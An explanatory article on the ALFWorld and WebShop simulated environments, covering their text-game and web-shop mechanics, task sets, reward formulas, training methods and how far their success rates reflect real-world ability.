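# ALFWorld and WebShop: how two simulated environments train and test AI agents, and what success in them shows

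## Why researchers train agents in simulated homes and shops

ALFWorld and WebShop are simulated environments in which researchers train and test AI agents. An environment is a program that shows an agent a situation, accepts its actions and returns the results. An agent is a model, today usually a language model, that chooses actions step by step to reach a goal. ALFWorld (2020) simulates the rooms of a house, which the agent explores by typing commands. WebShop (2022) simulates an online shop with about 1.18 million products and descriptions copied from Amazon. Many papers on training language-model agents report scores from both.

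### A household task and a shopping task

A typical ALFWorld task is "clean some bowl and put it in cabinet". The opening text lists the cabinets, drawers and appliances in the room but not their contents. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) follows a simple search script through this task. The script goes to cabinets 6, 5 and 4 in turn, finds the bowl in cabinet 4, cleans it and puts it away. The whole task takes ten steps. The environment responds to each command with a stock sentence, such as a list of the objects in a newly opened drawer, or "Nothing happens" when a command fails.

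A WebShop task starts with a customer's request. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a customer who wants white blackout shades, 66 inches wide and 66 inches high, that are easy to install. A human shopper typed most of that into the search bar, opened one product, went back, and searched again for "66 x 66 blackout shades", because product pages tend to abbreviate measurements. The shopper then opened a different product, picked the right size and colour, and clicked "Buy", earning the full score of 1 in eight actions. An agent the researchers had trained searched once, opened one product, bought it without choosing a size or colour, and scored 0.2.

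### Observation, action, reward

Both environments run the same loop: the environment sends an observation, such as a sentence about a cabinet or a page of search results, the agent replies with an action, and the environment updates and sends the next observation. At some point the environment also returns a reward, a number that rates the outcome and that training is meant to increase. WebShop returns a reward between 0 and 1 when the agent makes a purchase. For ALFWorld, *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a common scheme of 10 for success, 0 for failure and a penalty of 0.1 for each invalid command. An episode is one attempt at one task, and a trajectory is the record of its observations, actions and rewards. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks its next action.

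When the policy is a language model, everything in the loop is text. The ALFWorld prompt in *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) contains the task, the number of steps so far, the most recent observations and actions, the current observation, and a list of the commands the environment will currently accept (the valid-action list). The model writes its reasoning and then one command from the list. A program extracts the command, runs it in the environment, and adds the environment's reply to the next prompt.

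The agent never sees the whole house or shop. The bowl is in cabinet 4 from the start, but the agent has to go there to find out. Mathematicians call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state of the world depends only on its present state and the action. "Partially observable" means that the agent receives only clues about that state. *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018) defines a text game as a POMDP with seven parts, (S, T, A, Ω, O, R, γ). The table below applies them to the bowl task, with a<sub>t</sub> standing for the whole command at step t.

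| Part | Meaning | In the bowl task |
|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states of the world | the place and condition of every object in the room |
| A | the words from which the agent builds commands | "go", "take", "bowl", "cabinet" and so on |
| T(s<sub>t+1</sub> \| s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>) | the probability of each next state, given the state and the command | after "take", the bowl is in the agent's hand |
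| Ω | the possible observations | all the sentences that the game can print |
| O(o<sub>t</sub> \| s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t−1</sub>) | the probability of each observation, given the state and the last command | opening cabinet 4 reveals the bowl |
| R(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>) | the reward | a positive number once the clean bowl is in a cabinet |
| γ | a discount between 0 and 1 | a late success counts for less than an early one |

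The agent aims to maximize the expected value of Σ γ<sup>t</sup> r<sub>t</sub>, where r<sub>t</sub> is the reward at step t. With γ = 0.95, a reward that arrives after 10 steps keeps about 60% of its value, and one after 50 steps keeps about 8%.

Yao and colleagues define WebShop in nearly the same way. Each state is a web page, and the definition adds a set of customer requests. T is deterministic, so the same click on the same page always leads to the same result. The agent cannot see pages it has not opened or the product attributes that the program uses to compute the reward.

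Under partial observability, an agent sees only part of its environment's state, so it needs the history of the episode as well as the current observation. In a text game, for example, the reply "taken" may follow from picking up a blue key or a red apple, and an agent that reads only the latest reply cannot tell which. Yet researchers often supply very little of this history. The agents in *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) see only their two most recent steps, so the prompt no longer shows that an agent checked a cabinet ten steps earlier.

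### Learning by copying and learning by trial

There are two main ways to train a policy. One is imitation learning, in which the agent learns to copy the actions of a human or a scripted expert. WebShop recorded 1,012 human shopping episodes and trained a model to give a high probability to the button the person clicked on each page.

Recordings of an expert cover only the situations the expert got into, so an agent that learns by imitating them may make one wrong turn and end up somewhere the expert never was. In *ALFWorld*, Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) reduced this problem by letting the agent act for itself while a scripted expert supplied the correct command for each situation it reached. In rooms it had never seen, this agent completed 22% of tasks, compared with 9% for an agent trained on fixed recordings.

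In reinforcement learning (RL), the agent tries a task many times without being given correct answers. The environment returns a reward for each attempt, and training makes the actions from the better attempts more likely. An agent can find solutions that no expert demonstrated, but it can also learn nothing if no attempt succeeds. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) describes this as a notable problem for tasks such as booking a flight, where one mistake can ruin the whole sequence. A common remedy is to start with imitation and continue with RL.

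### Why a real home or a real shop will not do

Training an agent by trial and error takes a great many attempts, or episodes. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization* uses 16 tasks with eight attempts at each for every training update, and 250 updates per run. That makes 32,000 episodes, which could mean up to 1.6 million commands in ALFWorld. Other recent papers use 100 or 160 updates of the same size, or roughly 13,000 to 20,000 episodes. These totals are for one run of one method, and researchers commonly repeat the run with three random seeds.

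If a household robot needed five minutes per attempt, which is probably optimistic, 32,000 attempts would take 111 days nonstop. Simulation is far faster, and a text simulation is faster than a visual one. Shridhar and colleagues trained their small agent at 6.1 episodes per second in text and 0.9 per second in the matching 3-D simulator, which draws every scene and computes its physics. At those speeds, 32,000 episodes take about an hour and a half in text and ten hours in 3-D.

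Speed is less of an obstacle at a real online shop. WebShop reports that its agents took under eight seconds per episode on Amazon's own site, while a person took 815 seconds on average. At that pace, an agent could complete 32,000 episodes in three days. But each completed episode would end in an order that somebody has to pay for and return.

Training also needs a way to restart from the same point. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, run a group of attempts from an identical starting state and compare their rewards, so that a difference in reward reflects the agent's choices and not an easier starting state. A simulator can restore that state at once. In a real kitchen, someone would have to dirty the bowl again and put it back in cabinet 4, and some actions cannot be undone. Shridhar, Han and colleagues (2019), in *ALFRED*,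 describe an agent that slices the only apple in the room when the task calls for a whole one. In a real shop, stock and prices change regardless of what the agent does.

The last requirement is an automatic score. ALFWorld's program tracks the location of every object and can check the goal after each command. WebShop's program uses a fixed formula to compare the purchased product with the request. Real kitchens and Amazon don't provide such a score. For the trial on real sites, Yao and colleagues had to score every episode by hand, which is feasible for 100 shopping requests but impractical for 32,000.

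Simulation is also safer. A badly trained agent in WebShop cannot spend anyone's money.

### Where the two environments came from

ALFWorld combines two earlier projects. TextWorld, which a team led from Microsoft Research released in 2018, generates text adventure games with adjustable difficulty. The team liked text because it leaves out physical detail, so an agent can learn that opening a door gives access to the next room without having to turn a knob in three dimensions. ALFRED, from 2019, includes more of that detail. It sets household tasks in 120 simulated 3-D rooms, where an agent sees images, moves in small steps and marks the object it wants to handle pixel by pixel. People wrote 25,743 instructions for these tasks, and the first model trained on them succeeded less than 5% of the time.

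ALFWorld adds a text-game version of ALFRED's 3-D simulated rooms. The text game was meant as practice for the embodied environment, where the agent sees images and moves a body. An agent would learn in text what a task requires (find the apple, wash it, put it in the fridge) and then apply that knowledge in 3-D.

WebShop builds on work that began with *World of Bits* (2017). Shi, Karpathy and colleagues wanted agents to learn on real websites with a keyboard and mouse. Because websites keep changing, they saved the web traffic and replayed it offline, so every agent got the same frozen copy of a site. Follow-up work concentrated on MiniWoB, a related set of small web tasks. Yao and colleagues, who built WebShop, thought those tasks were too short and involved little decision-making across several pages. They also thought mouse clicks and keystrokes were too low-level to scale. WebShop therefore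 gives the agent only two kinds of action, searching for a phrase and choosing a button, in a shop large enough that the first result is often wrong.

### From small networks to a standard pair

The first agents in both environments were built specifically for them. ALFWorld's was a small network that produced commands one word fragment at a time. The researchers tried RL first but switched to imitation because the chance of producing a valid ten-fragment command at random was about 7 in 10<sup>44</sup>. Their best agent solved 37% of the text tasks in unseen rooms. In WebShop, success meant earning the full reward of 1, and an agent trained by imitation succeeded in 29.1% of episodes. Adding RL after imitation gave a success rate of 28.7%, and RL without imitation did worse than a rule that buys the first search result. Human experts succeeded in 59.6% of episodes.

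A large language model overtook these agents without any training on the tasks. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave Google's PaLM model one or two worked examples in its prompt and let it write thoughts between its actions. PaLM solved 71% of ALFWorld's unseen tasks with the best of six prompts, and 57% on average across the six. It solved 40% of WebShop's tasks. After that, it made less sense to build a special network for either environment.

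Researchers returned to RL once they could start with a language model. Such a model already writes grammatical commands, and the prompt usually lists the valid ones, so the problem that ALFWorld's makers couldn't overcome is largely gone. In 2025 Feng and colleagues used both environments to compare RL methods on two small open models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Many later papers used the same models and environments, with nearly the same settings.

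That was still the pattern in November 2026. *Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 96.1% in ALFWorld and 82.6% in WebShop with the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 14.8% and 7.8% without training. *BLPO* (2026) tests another RL method on the pair, "following prior work", and *G-Skill* (2026) tests one more. *Pushing the Error Frontier* (2026) adds other environments, including MiniHack, a set of dungeon-game tasks. Researchers use the pair partly by convention, since they need older scores to compare new methods against. Low cost is another reason, because a training run fits on two to four graphics processors.

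### Three uses of one score

Researchers use these environments for three purposes, and the same percentage means something different in each.

ALFWorld was designed as a training ground. A training ground works if the agent learns a skill there that it can use somewhere else. The training score matters little in itself, so researchers also have to test how the agent performs in the other setting.

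Most of the recent papers use ALFWorld and WebShop to test training methods. Researchers keep the model, the tasks and the number of attempts the same, change the method, and compare how much each version learns. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares four methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and reports overall ALFWorld success rates of 75.8%, 85.5%, 87.8% and 90.1%. Such a comparison can be sound even if the environment doesn't resemble a real home, but it needs equal conditions and tasks hard enough for differences between the methods to show.

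For a score to be evidence of real-world ability, the simulated task must also require the abilities that the real one requires, and there is now good reason to doubt that ALFWorld's tasks do. The script that found the bowl in cabinet 4 visits furniture in an order fixed by how often such objects turned up there in the training games, and at each stop it checks only whether the object is present. Chen and Chen ran it on all 134 unseen tasks and it solved every one, while a 7-billion-parameter model trained with RL solved 91.8%. The script would be of little use in a real kitchen, so a high success rate in ALFWorld is possible with hardly any household ability, though it doesn't prove that a given agent lacks that ability.

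WebShop has somewhat better evidence that success in the simulator carries over to real sites. Its agent trained with imitation learning and reinforcement learning succeeded on 25% of requests on Amazon and 21% on eBay, close to its 28.7% in the simulator. But this was a small test of weak agents from 2022, and it doesn't show whether an agent that scores 82.6% today would keep its lead on a live site.

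The script's perfect score also weakens comparisons between methods, though less severely. All the methods face the same games, so the ranking still shows which one learns those games best. But part of what they learn may be where bowls usually are in ALFWorld, and a method that learns this quickly may not be the best one for teaching an agent to search.

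## How ALFWorld turns a simulated house into a text game

ALFWorld pairs each 3-D scene from ALFRED, which runs in a simulator called THOR, with a text game about the same furniture and objects. Shridhar and colleagues linked the two with a written description of each room. The text game runs on that description alone, so it leaves out anything the description omits, such as the size of a pot. Language-model agents usually play only the text game.

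### From a 3-D room to a list of facts

The description uses PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, a notation from 1998 for stating planning problems so that a program can solve them. A PDDL description has two parts. The problem file covers one task in one room and lists what is in the room, what is true at the start, and what has to be true at the end. The domain file contains the rules, which are the same in every room. Each rule states when an action is possible and which facts it changes.

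An ALFRED room has portable objects, such as apples and mugs, and fixed receptacles. A receptacle is anything that can hold an object, so a sofa counts as one. In the text game, each item is named by its class and a number, such as "apple 1" or "cabinet 4".

Shridhar and colleagues give the example of an agent standing at a closed microwave with a mug inside. Four facts describe the situation:

at(player, microwave) ⊗ in(mug, microwave) ⊗ closed(microwave) ⊗ openable(microwave)

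The sign ⊗ comes from linear logic and here means that all four facts are true at the same time. If the agent types "open microwave", the game replaces closed(microwave) with open(microwave) and leaves the other three facts unchanged.

The TextWorld engine does this with a planning program and a text generator. The planning program, Fast Downward, keeps the list of facts and updates it after each command. The text generator then picks a sentence template that suits the command and the new facts, and fills in the names. The mug was on the list of facts all along, but the reply first mentions it when the microwave opens, because the generator describes the contents of a receptacle only when the agent is there and the receptacle is open.

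### The rules behind the commands

*SCOPE* (2026), a paper on planning with language models, presents its own full set of PDDL rules for ALFRED tasks, each matched to a single ALFWorld command. These rules are not the game's original file, but they are a good guide to how it behaves. The table paraphrases them and adds the kind of reply the game gives.

| Command | Conditions | What changes | Reply |
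|---|---|---|---|
| go to | the agent is somewhere else | the agent is at the receptacle | its contents, or a note that it is closed |
| open | the agent is at a closed receptacle | the receptacle is open | its contents |
| close | the agent is at an open receptacle | the receptacle is closed | confirmation |
| take | the object is where the agent is, in plain reach, and the agent's hand is empty | the object is in the agent's hand | confirmation |
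| put (later "move") | the agent holds the object and is at a receptacle that is not closed | the object is in or on the receptacle, and the hand is empty | confirmation |
| clean | the agent holds a washable object at a sink | the object is clean | confirmation |
| heat | the agent holds a heatable object at a microwave | the object is hot and no longer cool | confirmation |
| cool | the agent holds a coolable object at a fridge | the object is cool and no longer hot | confirmation |
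| use | a lamp or other switchable object is where the agent is | the object is on | confirmation |

Three more commands only return information. "Look" describes the agent's surroundings, "inventory" lists what it is carrying, and "examine" describes a receptacle or an object, including whether the object is hot, cold or clean.

### A hot apple for the fridge

*StateAct* (Rozanov and Rei, 2024) gives language models a worked example of the task "put a hot apple in fridge". The opening text lists 29 receptacles in a kitchen, 13 of them cabinets, but no objects. The agent finishes the task in eight commands.

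| Step | Command | Facts that change | What the reply reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | go to fridge 1 | the agent is at the fridge | the fridge is closed |
| 2 | open fridge 1 | the fridge is open | a cup and an egg, but no apple |
| 3 | go to diningtable 1 | the agent is at the table | an apple and 15 other things |
| 4 | take apple 1 from diningtable 1 | the apple is in the agent's hand and no longer on the table | the command worked |
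| 5 | go to microwave 1 | the agent is at the microwave | the microwave is closed |
| 6 | heat apple 1 with microwave 1 | the apple is hot | the command worked |
| 7 | go to fridge 1 | the agent is at the fridge | the fridge is still open, with the cup and egg inside |
| 8 | put apple 1 in/on fridge 1 | the apple is in the fridge, and the hand is empty | the task is complete |

The goal specifies only a type of object, so the agent can use any apple. After step 8, the list of facts shows that an apple is both hot and in the fridge, and the episode ends.

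Unlike in a real kitchen, the microwave door stays shut and the apple stays in the agent's hand while it heats. The prompt in *StateFlow* (2024) includes a reminder that the agent need not open the microwave or put anything in it. A hot apple also stays hot if left in the fridge, because only the command "cool" lowers an object's temperature. To deliver a cool apple, the agent has to hold it at the fridge and type "cool apple 1 with fridge 1".

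### What "heat" stands for in 3-D

An agent in the 3-D version can move ahead, turn left or right, look up or down, pick things up, put them down, open and close them, and switch them on or off. THOR has no command for heating, so to heat an apple the agent has to open the microwave, put the apple inside, close the door, switch the microwave on and take the apple out.

"Go to" is a similar shorthand. In the 3-D version, Shridhar and colleagues use a route planner with a ready-made map of the room. The planner finds the shortest path between two viewpoints and turns it into forward steps, turns and camera tilts. In the text game, the agent moves between any two receptacles with one command, whatever lies between them. "Clean" and "cool" also stand for several movements each.

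### Six types of task

Every task belongs to one of six types. Each type has two goal templates, and the game uses one or the other with equal probability.

| Type | Goal templates | Training | Seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick & Place | put a [object] in [place]; put some [object] on [place] | 790 | 35 | 24 |
| Examine in Light | look at [object] under the [lamp]; examine the [object] with the [lamp] | 308 | 13 | 18 |
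| Clean & Place | put a clean [object] in [place]; clean some [object] and put it in [place] | 650 | 27 | 31 |
| Heat & Place | put a hot [object] in [place]; heat some [object] and put it in [place] | 459 | 16 | 23 |
| Cool & Place | put a cool [object] in [place]; cool some [object] and put it in [place] | 533 | 25 | 21 |
| Pick Two & Place | put two [object] in [place]; find two [object] and put them in [place] | 813 | 24 | 17 |
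| All | | 3,553 | 140 | 134 |

The wording of the goal in an Examine in Light task can mislead, because the agent succeeds by holding the object while the lamp is on. In one published walkthrough, the goal is "examine the alarmclock with the desklamp". The agent picks up an alarm clock from the desk, carries it to the side table where the lamp stands, and wins by typing "use desklamp 1", without ever typing "examine".

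In a Pick Two task the agent has to make two trips, because it can carry only one object at a time. In another walkthrough the agent finds one remote control on a side table and puts it on the armchair. It then looks on a dresser, another side table and the sofa before it finds the second remote.

The training games use only the template goals. For a separate test, Shridhar and colleagues used goals that people had written for ALFRED. These goals contain 66 verbs and 189 nouns that are not in the templates, including "chill" and "rag".

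### What the two test sets measure

The rooms come from ALFRED's 120 scenes, which are split evenly among kitchens, bedrooms, bathrooms and living rooms. Both test sets contain only games the agent has not played, but one set differs more from the training games than the other.

A seen task repeats a combination of task type, object, receptacle and room from training, but changes the objects' locations, number and appearance. If the training game had three red pencils in a drawer, the test game might have two blue ones on a shelf. Shridhar and colleagues meant this set to measure in-distribution generalization, or how well an agent handles new cases of a familiar kind.

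An unseen task always takes place in a room that was not in the training set, with different receptacles and layout. The pairing of object and receptacle, such as a mug and a coffee machine, may still be familiar from training. The unseen set was meant to measure out-of-distribution generalization, or how well a skill works in surroundings unlike those in training.

The text version removes much of what makes an unfamiliar room difficult. The game prints "pencil 2" without the pencil's colour, and the layout hardly matters because the agent can reach any receptacle with one command. A new room is therefore a new list of mostly familiar nouns, with objects in new places. This fits the first results, in which the agent that Shridhar and colleagues trained on all six task types solved 37% of unseen tasks in text and 40% of seen ones. A version trained only on Cool & Place solved 60% of the seen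 tasks of that type and all 21 unseen ones. The unseen set is therefore not always harder, and a high score on it is weaker evidence of flexibility than the name "unseen" suggests.

The sets are also small. With 17 unseen Pick Two tasks, one more success raises the score for that type by six percentage points.

### All or nothing, within 50 steps

One ALFRED measure gives partial credit. "Put a hot potato on the countertop" has three conditions: something is hot, a potato is on the countertop, and a hot potato is on the countertop. An agent that puts a cold potato there meets only the second and scores 0.33.

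*PACE* (2026) describes the text game's scoring as all or nothing, with no partial credit. An agent that heats the potato but leaves it on the wrong table gets the same result as one that never finds a potato. Researchers choose the training rewards for success and failure. For example, ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.common.workflows.envs.alfworld.alfworld_workflow*, part of a framework for training language models, gives a reward of −0.1 to an episode that ends without success.

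Shridhar and colleagues stop an episode after 50 commands, and this became the usual limit. Most tasks need far fewer. In the 600 ALFRED tasks that *SCOPE* uses, the average number of actions ranges from about 9 for Examine in Light to about 20 for Cool & Place. But searching for an object can use up the remaining commands. Suppose the cabinets, drawer, fridge and microwave in the apple kitchen all start closed. Looking into all 29 receptacles would take 29 "go to" commands and 16 "open" commands. If the apple were in the last one, the agent would need five more commands to take, heat and deliver it, finishing on the fiftieth.

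The living room with the two remote controls has 31 receptacles, including 21 drawers and one cabinet. If those 22 start closed, looking everywhere takes 53 commands, so an agent needs some idea of where to look first. Good guesses matter even more under lower step limits, such as 30 in ModelScope's framework and 20 in *LifeMem* (2026).

### "Nothing happens"

ALFWorld replies "Nothing happens" to a failed command, whether the cause is a misspelled name, a full hand, a closed drawer or an object in another part of the room. It gives the same reply to a command that would change nothing. In an example from *RewardFlow* (2026), an agent already at cabinet 1 types "go to cabinet 1" again and gets this reply. Each failed command still uses a step.

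*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes an episode in which this reply misled an agent. The task was to put a clean cloth on the countertop. The agent picked up a hand towel and tried to clean it at the sink, but nothing happened, probably because the game doesn't treat a hand towel as washable. It then tried to take a bar of soap and, at the countertop, a real cloth. Nothing happened either time because it was still holding the towel. It only had to put the towel down, but it couldn't tell whether its hand was full or the objects couldn't be picked up, and it spent the rest of the attempt on similar commands.

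Such failures can lower an agent's score considerably. Shridhar and colleagues noticed that their agent, which always chose the most likely words, tended to repeat a failed command indefinitely, so they let it try up to five alternatives whenever a command failed. These retries raised its success rate on seen tasks from 19% to 40%.

### How later releases changed the wording

In the original game, an agent had to type "put apple 1 in/on fridge 1", with the slash. Rozanov and Rei found that language models often wrote just "in" or "on", as a person would, and that the game rejected both. They corrected these commands automatically, and the December 2024 release of ALFWorld later changed the required command to "move apple 1 to fridge 1".

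Researchers have had to adapt their prompts. In *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025), the instructions include a warning that "put" no longer works, and the *LifeMem* prompt has "ALWAYS" in capitals before the new form. But *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) still lists "put (object) in/on (receptacle)" among the available actions, which would work only in an older release or with a program that translates the command. Five of the six task types end with placing an object, so an agent that uses only the wrong form would fail all five.

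The replies have changed as well. The 2020 game printed "You arrive at loc 9", and the number matched nothing else in the text. The episodes in *RewardFlow* have "You arrive at cabinet 1" instead, which makes it easier for an agent to keep track of where it is.

### What the designers left out

Shridhar and colleagues simplified ALFRED by dropping the tasks that involve slicing, although the command "slice" still appears in many prompts. They simplified it further by dropping tasks with portable containers, such as putting a spoon in a bowl and then moving the bowl. They also left out ALFRED's step-by-step instructions, such as "turn around and walk over to the microwave", which makes the tasks harder because the agent has only the goal.

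Without slicing, few mistakes are permanent. An agent that puts a mug in the wrong cabinet can usually go back for it, though this uses extra steps.

Using text simplifies the house in other ways. Objects in the game have no size, so a large pot fits into a small microwave. The agent cannot bump into a table or get stuck in a corner. It also never misperceives objects. If the game's reply lists a tomato, there is one, whereas the object-recognition software in the 3-D version can miss a tomato or mistake it for an apple. Shridhar and colleagues gave all three differences as reasons why an agent that does well in text does worse in 3-D.

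### What a task asks of an agent

Because the text game has no sizes, distances or images, the main difficulty is finding the object. The agent needs to search systematically, starting with likely places, opening closed containers and skipping places it has already checked.

The agent also has to remember what it has seen and done. If it passes a second remote control while carrying the first, it should know where to return. Rozanov and Rei tested how much a running record helps. Their GPT-3.5 agent wrote down its goal, its location and what it was carrying before every command. It solved 77% of the 134 unseen tasks, compared with 64% for ReAct, which writes free-form thoughts. It also took fewer steps, averaging 19 to ReAct's 31. But when the agent kept the same notes in JSON, a data format for programs, its success rate fell to 59%, so the benefit depended on the format as well as the information.

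The order of steps matters too, since an agent cannot heat a potato it has not picked up, but the order hardly varies within a task type. The scripted expert that Shridhar and colleagues wrote for Heat & Place always follows the same six stages: find the object, pick it up, find the microwave, heat the object, find the destination, and put the object there. An agent that learns one such sequence for each task type needs little further planning.

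The agent must still word its commands exactly, but a list of valid actions removes most of that difficulty. Shridhar and colleagues provide this list for the text version but not the 3-D one. The agent can also use the list to infer which conditions hold. For example, "heat apple 1 with microwave 1" appears only when the agent is at the microwave and holding the apple. In the towel episode, a list with no "take" command would have strongly suggested that the agent's hand was full.

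Shridhar and colleagues tried training agents with the list of possible actions in 2020 and gave it up. The agents quickly overfit the training games without learning what objects are for or what an action requires, and they solved no tasks in 3-D. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* tests agents both with the list and without it, when they have to know for themselves which actions are possible.

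## How WebShop imitates an online shop and scores a purchase

WebShop is a working website with a search bar, product pages and a "Buy" button, but the purchases are simulated. An episode ends when the agent buys a product. Yao and colleagues designed the reward to give partial credit, so an agent can earn most of it by buying a product that the customer would return.

### Four kinds of page

The agent can either search for a phrase or choose a button, depending on the page.

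| Page | What it contains | What the agent can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Search | the request and a search bar | search for a phrase |
| Results | ten products, with titles and prices | open a product, turn to the next or previous page, return to the search page |
| Item | one product's title, price and options, such as size and colour | select options, open the description or overview, go back, buy |
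| Item detail | the description or other details of the product | go back to the item page |

The agent can search only on the search page, so it has to choose "Back to Search" before it can try a second query. The code that Yao and colleagues released also gives the agent a list of the buttons on the current page, so it only has to pick one, whereas it has to write its search queries itself.

In one example, a customer wants a small, portable folding desk that comes fully assembled. The agent searches, and the first results include a folding breakfast tray and a folding bed desk. It opens a folding laptop table that costs $109 and comes in black, khaki or white. It picks a colour, reads the details, returns to the item page and buys the table. It receives a reward of 1.

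WebShop can show each page in two ways. The HTML view looks like an ordinary online shop, and the people who tested WebShop used this view. Agents normally get the simple view, which is plain text with markers around each button's name. After the agent selects an option, the next observation starts with a sentence such as "You have clicked 32 gb". A short program can translate another shop's pages into the same format, and Yao and colleagues used one for their test on Amazon and eBay.

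The simple view leaves out the product photographs. The original agents received them separately, as a list of numbers from an image-recognition network. Without images, the imitation-trained agent's success rate fell from 29.0% to 28.4%, a smaller change than the usual variation between training runs. A small effect is expected, because the requests and the scoring both depend on text alone. The human shoppers were also told not to judge by the picture. Socks that look blue in a photograph don't count as blue unless the text mentions the color.

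### A million products and a keyword search

To build the catalogue, Yao and colleagues searched Amazon for 313 sub-category names, such as "Pendants and Chandeliers", from five categories (fashion, beauty, electronics, furniture and food). After removing duplicates, they had 1,181,436 products, with an average of 263 words of text each and 842,849 different options overall. The example in the released code loads only 1,000 of these products.

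The product text is as untidy as Amazon's. Sellers pack titles with keywords, and some option names, such as "d17(dedicated right, back)", make no sense to an outsider. Some prices look wrong. *webshop state reward pairs*, a published log of purchases and their scores, lists both a 4.5-ounce bag of popcorn and a dining table with two chairs at $100.0. The $100 is probably a placeholder for a missing price, and it put the popcorn over the customer's $40 limit.

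The search engine uses BM25, a standard formula for ranking texts by keywords. BM25 gives a product points for each query word in its text. Rare words earn more points than common ones, repeating a word helps less and less, and a match in a short text counts for more than one in a long text. Because the formula compares words rather than their meanings, a search for "rain" does not find a shoe whose seller wrote only "waterproof". The engine returns the 50 best matches for each query, on five pages of ten. The same query always returns the same products, which makes experiments easy to repeat. Yao and colleagues suggested that a later version could mix in promoted products or disturb the ranking, as a real shop might.

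Yao and colleagues tested how often pasting the whole request into the search bar finds the product it describes. The product was on the first page of results nearly a third of the time, but more than half the time it was not among the 50 results. A good query therefore has to be shorter than the request, or use a seller's words in place of the customer's. For example, the instructions for human shoppers suggest trying "lightweight climbing shoe vinyl" if the first queries for a lightweight hiking shoe made of vinyl acetate go badly.

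### Requests written from the answer

Yao and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to write the requests. Each worker saw a product's title, category, options and tags, which are short phrases that describe the product (the paper calls them "attributes"). The worker ticked at least one tag and at least one option, then wrote a request that would lead a shopping assistant to that product.

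In one worked example, for a packet of eye patches, the request was for a large blue patch with hyaluronic acid and collagen that works on dark circles. Workers could reword the tags and options but were not supposed to copy the title. The job paid 15 cents per request, and 213 people qualified for it. They wrote 12,087 requests, averaging about 16 words each. Yao and colleagues set aside 500 of them for testing.

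WebShop adds a price limit that the form did not ask workers for, so every request in the log ends with a phrase such as "price lower than 50.00 dollars". The limit is always higher than the price of the product that the worker saw.

This method guarantees that every request has at least one right answer, which a real customer's request may not have. It also makes automatic scoring possible, because the program can score a purchase against the ticked boxes without interpreting the written request. But the boxes and the request can differ. If a worker mentions a detail without ticking a box for it, the agent earns no credit for matching it. If the worker ticks a tag and then describes it badly, the agent still has to find a product with that tag.

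Yao and colleagues warned that some tags, such as "easy to use", are too general to convey much, while some options are so unusual that they almost identify the product. An agent can search for the unusual option name and ignore the rest of the request.

Writing requests by hand limits the size of the task set, which has roughly one request for every hundred products in the catalogue. In the master's thesis *Learning Language through Interactions with the Digital World*, Yang (2023), one of WebShop's makers, tried to automate part of the work by training a language model to produce a product's tags from its text. With 2,000 training examples, the model got 72.2% of the tags right. Yang left automating the requests themselves to future work.

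### The 670 hidden tags

The tags began as pairs of neighbouring words in product titles and descriptions. Yao and colleagues ranked these pairs by TF-IDF, which is high for a phrase that appears often in one text but in few others. They then read the top 200 pairs in each category and removed those that made no sense or gave too little information.

A word pair became a tag only if it could complete one of four statements: the product is good for something, has something, is something, or has a certain quality. "Dry skin" qualified because a cream can be good for dry skin. "Oz ml" and "men women" were rejected as meaningless, and "hair color" as too vague. This left 670 tags, and the average product has about three of them.

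The agent can't see the tags, so it has to use the request to work out what the customer wants, and the product's text to work out whether the product has it. In the folding desk example, the customer's words "already fully assembled" express the tag "no assembly".

Because the tags come from sellers' phrases, a product can have a quality but lack the tag for it. If one seller writes "lightweight" and another writes "easy to carry", only the first seller's product matches a request with the tag "lightweight". People also chose the final tags by hand, which Yao and colleagues acknowledged could introduce bias, for example if the labeller knew more about sports equipment than about makeup.

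### The reward formula

When the agent buys something, WebShop computes

r = r<sub>type</sub> × (|U<sub>att</sub> ∩ Y<sub>att</sub>| + |U<sub>opt</sub> ∩ Y<sub>opt</sub>| + P) / (|U<sub>att</sub>| + |U<sub>opt</sub>| + 1)

U is the set of what the customer asked for, and Y is the set of what the agent bought. The sign ∩ means "what both sets contain", and the vertical bars mean "the number of things in".

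| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| U<sub>att</sub>, U<sub>opt</sub> | the tags and options that the worker ticked for the request |
| Y<sub>att</sub>, Y<sub>opt</sub> | the tags of the purchased product, and the options that the agent selected |
| P | 1 if the price is within the customer's limit, and 0 if it is higher |
| r<sub>type</sub> | a factor from 0 to 1 that lowers the reward for the wrong kind of product |

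The fraction is the share of the customer's conditions that the purchase meets. Each tag counts as one condition, each option as one, and the price as one.

Yao and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants black-and-blue sneakers that are "good in rain weather", have "puffy soles" and cost less than $90. The request has four conditions: the tags "waterproof" and "soft sole", the colour option and the price limit. If the agent buys a sneaker, so that r<sub>type</sub> is 1, it could earn the following rewards.

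| Purchase | Conditions met | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| both tags, right colour, $85 | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| "waterproof" but not "soft sole", right colour, $85 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| both tags, no colour selected, $85 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| both tags, right colour, $95 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| neither tag, wrong colour, $85 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |

The formula weights every condition equally, so a shoe that is $5 over the price limit loses as much of the reward as one that isn't waterproof. A mistake lowers the reward more when the customer sets fewer conditions. If the customer asks for only one tag and a price limit, missing the tag halves the reward.

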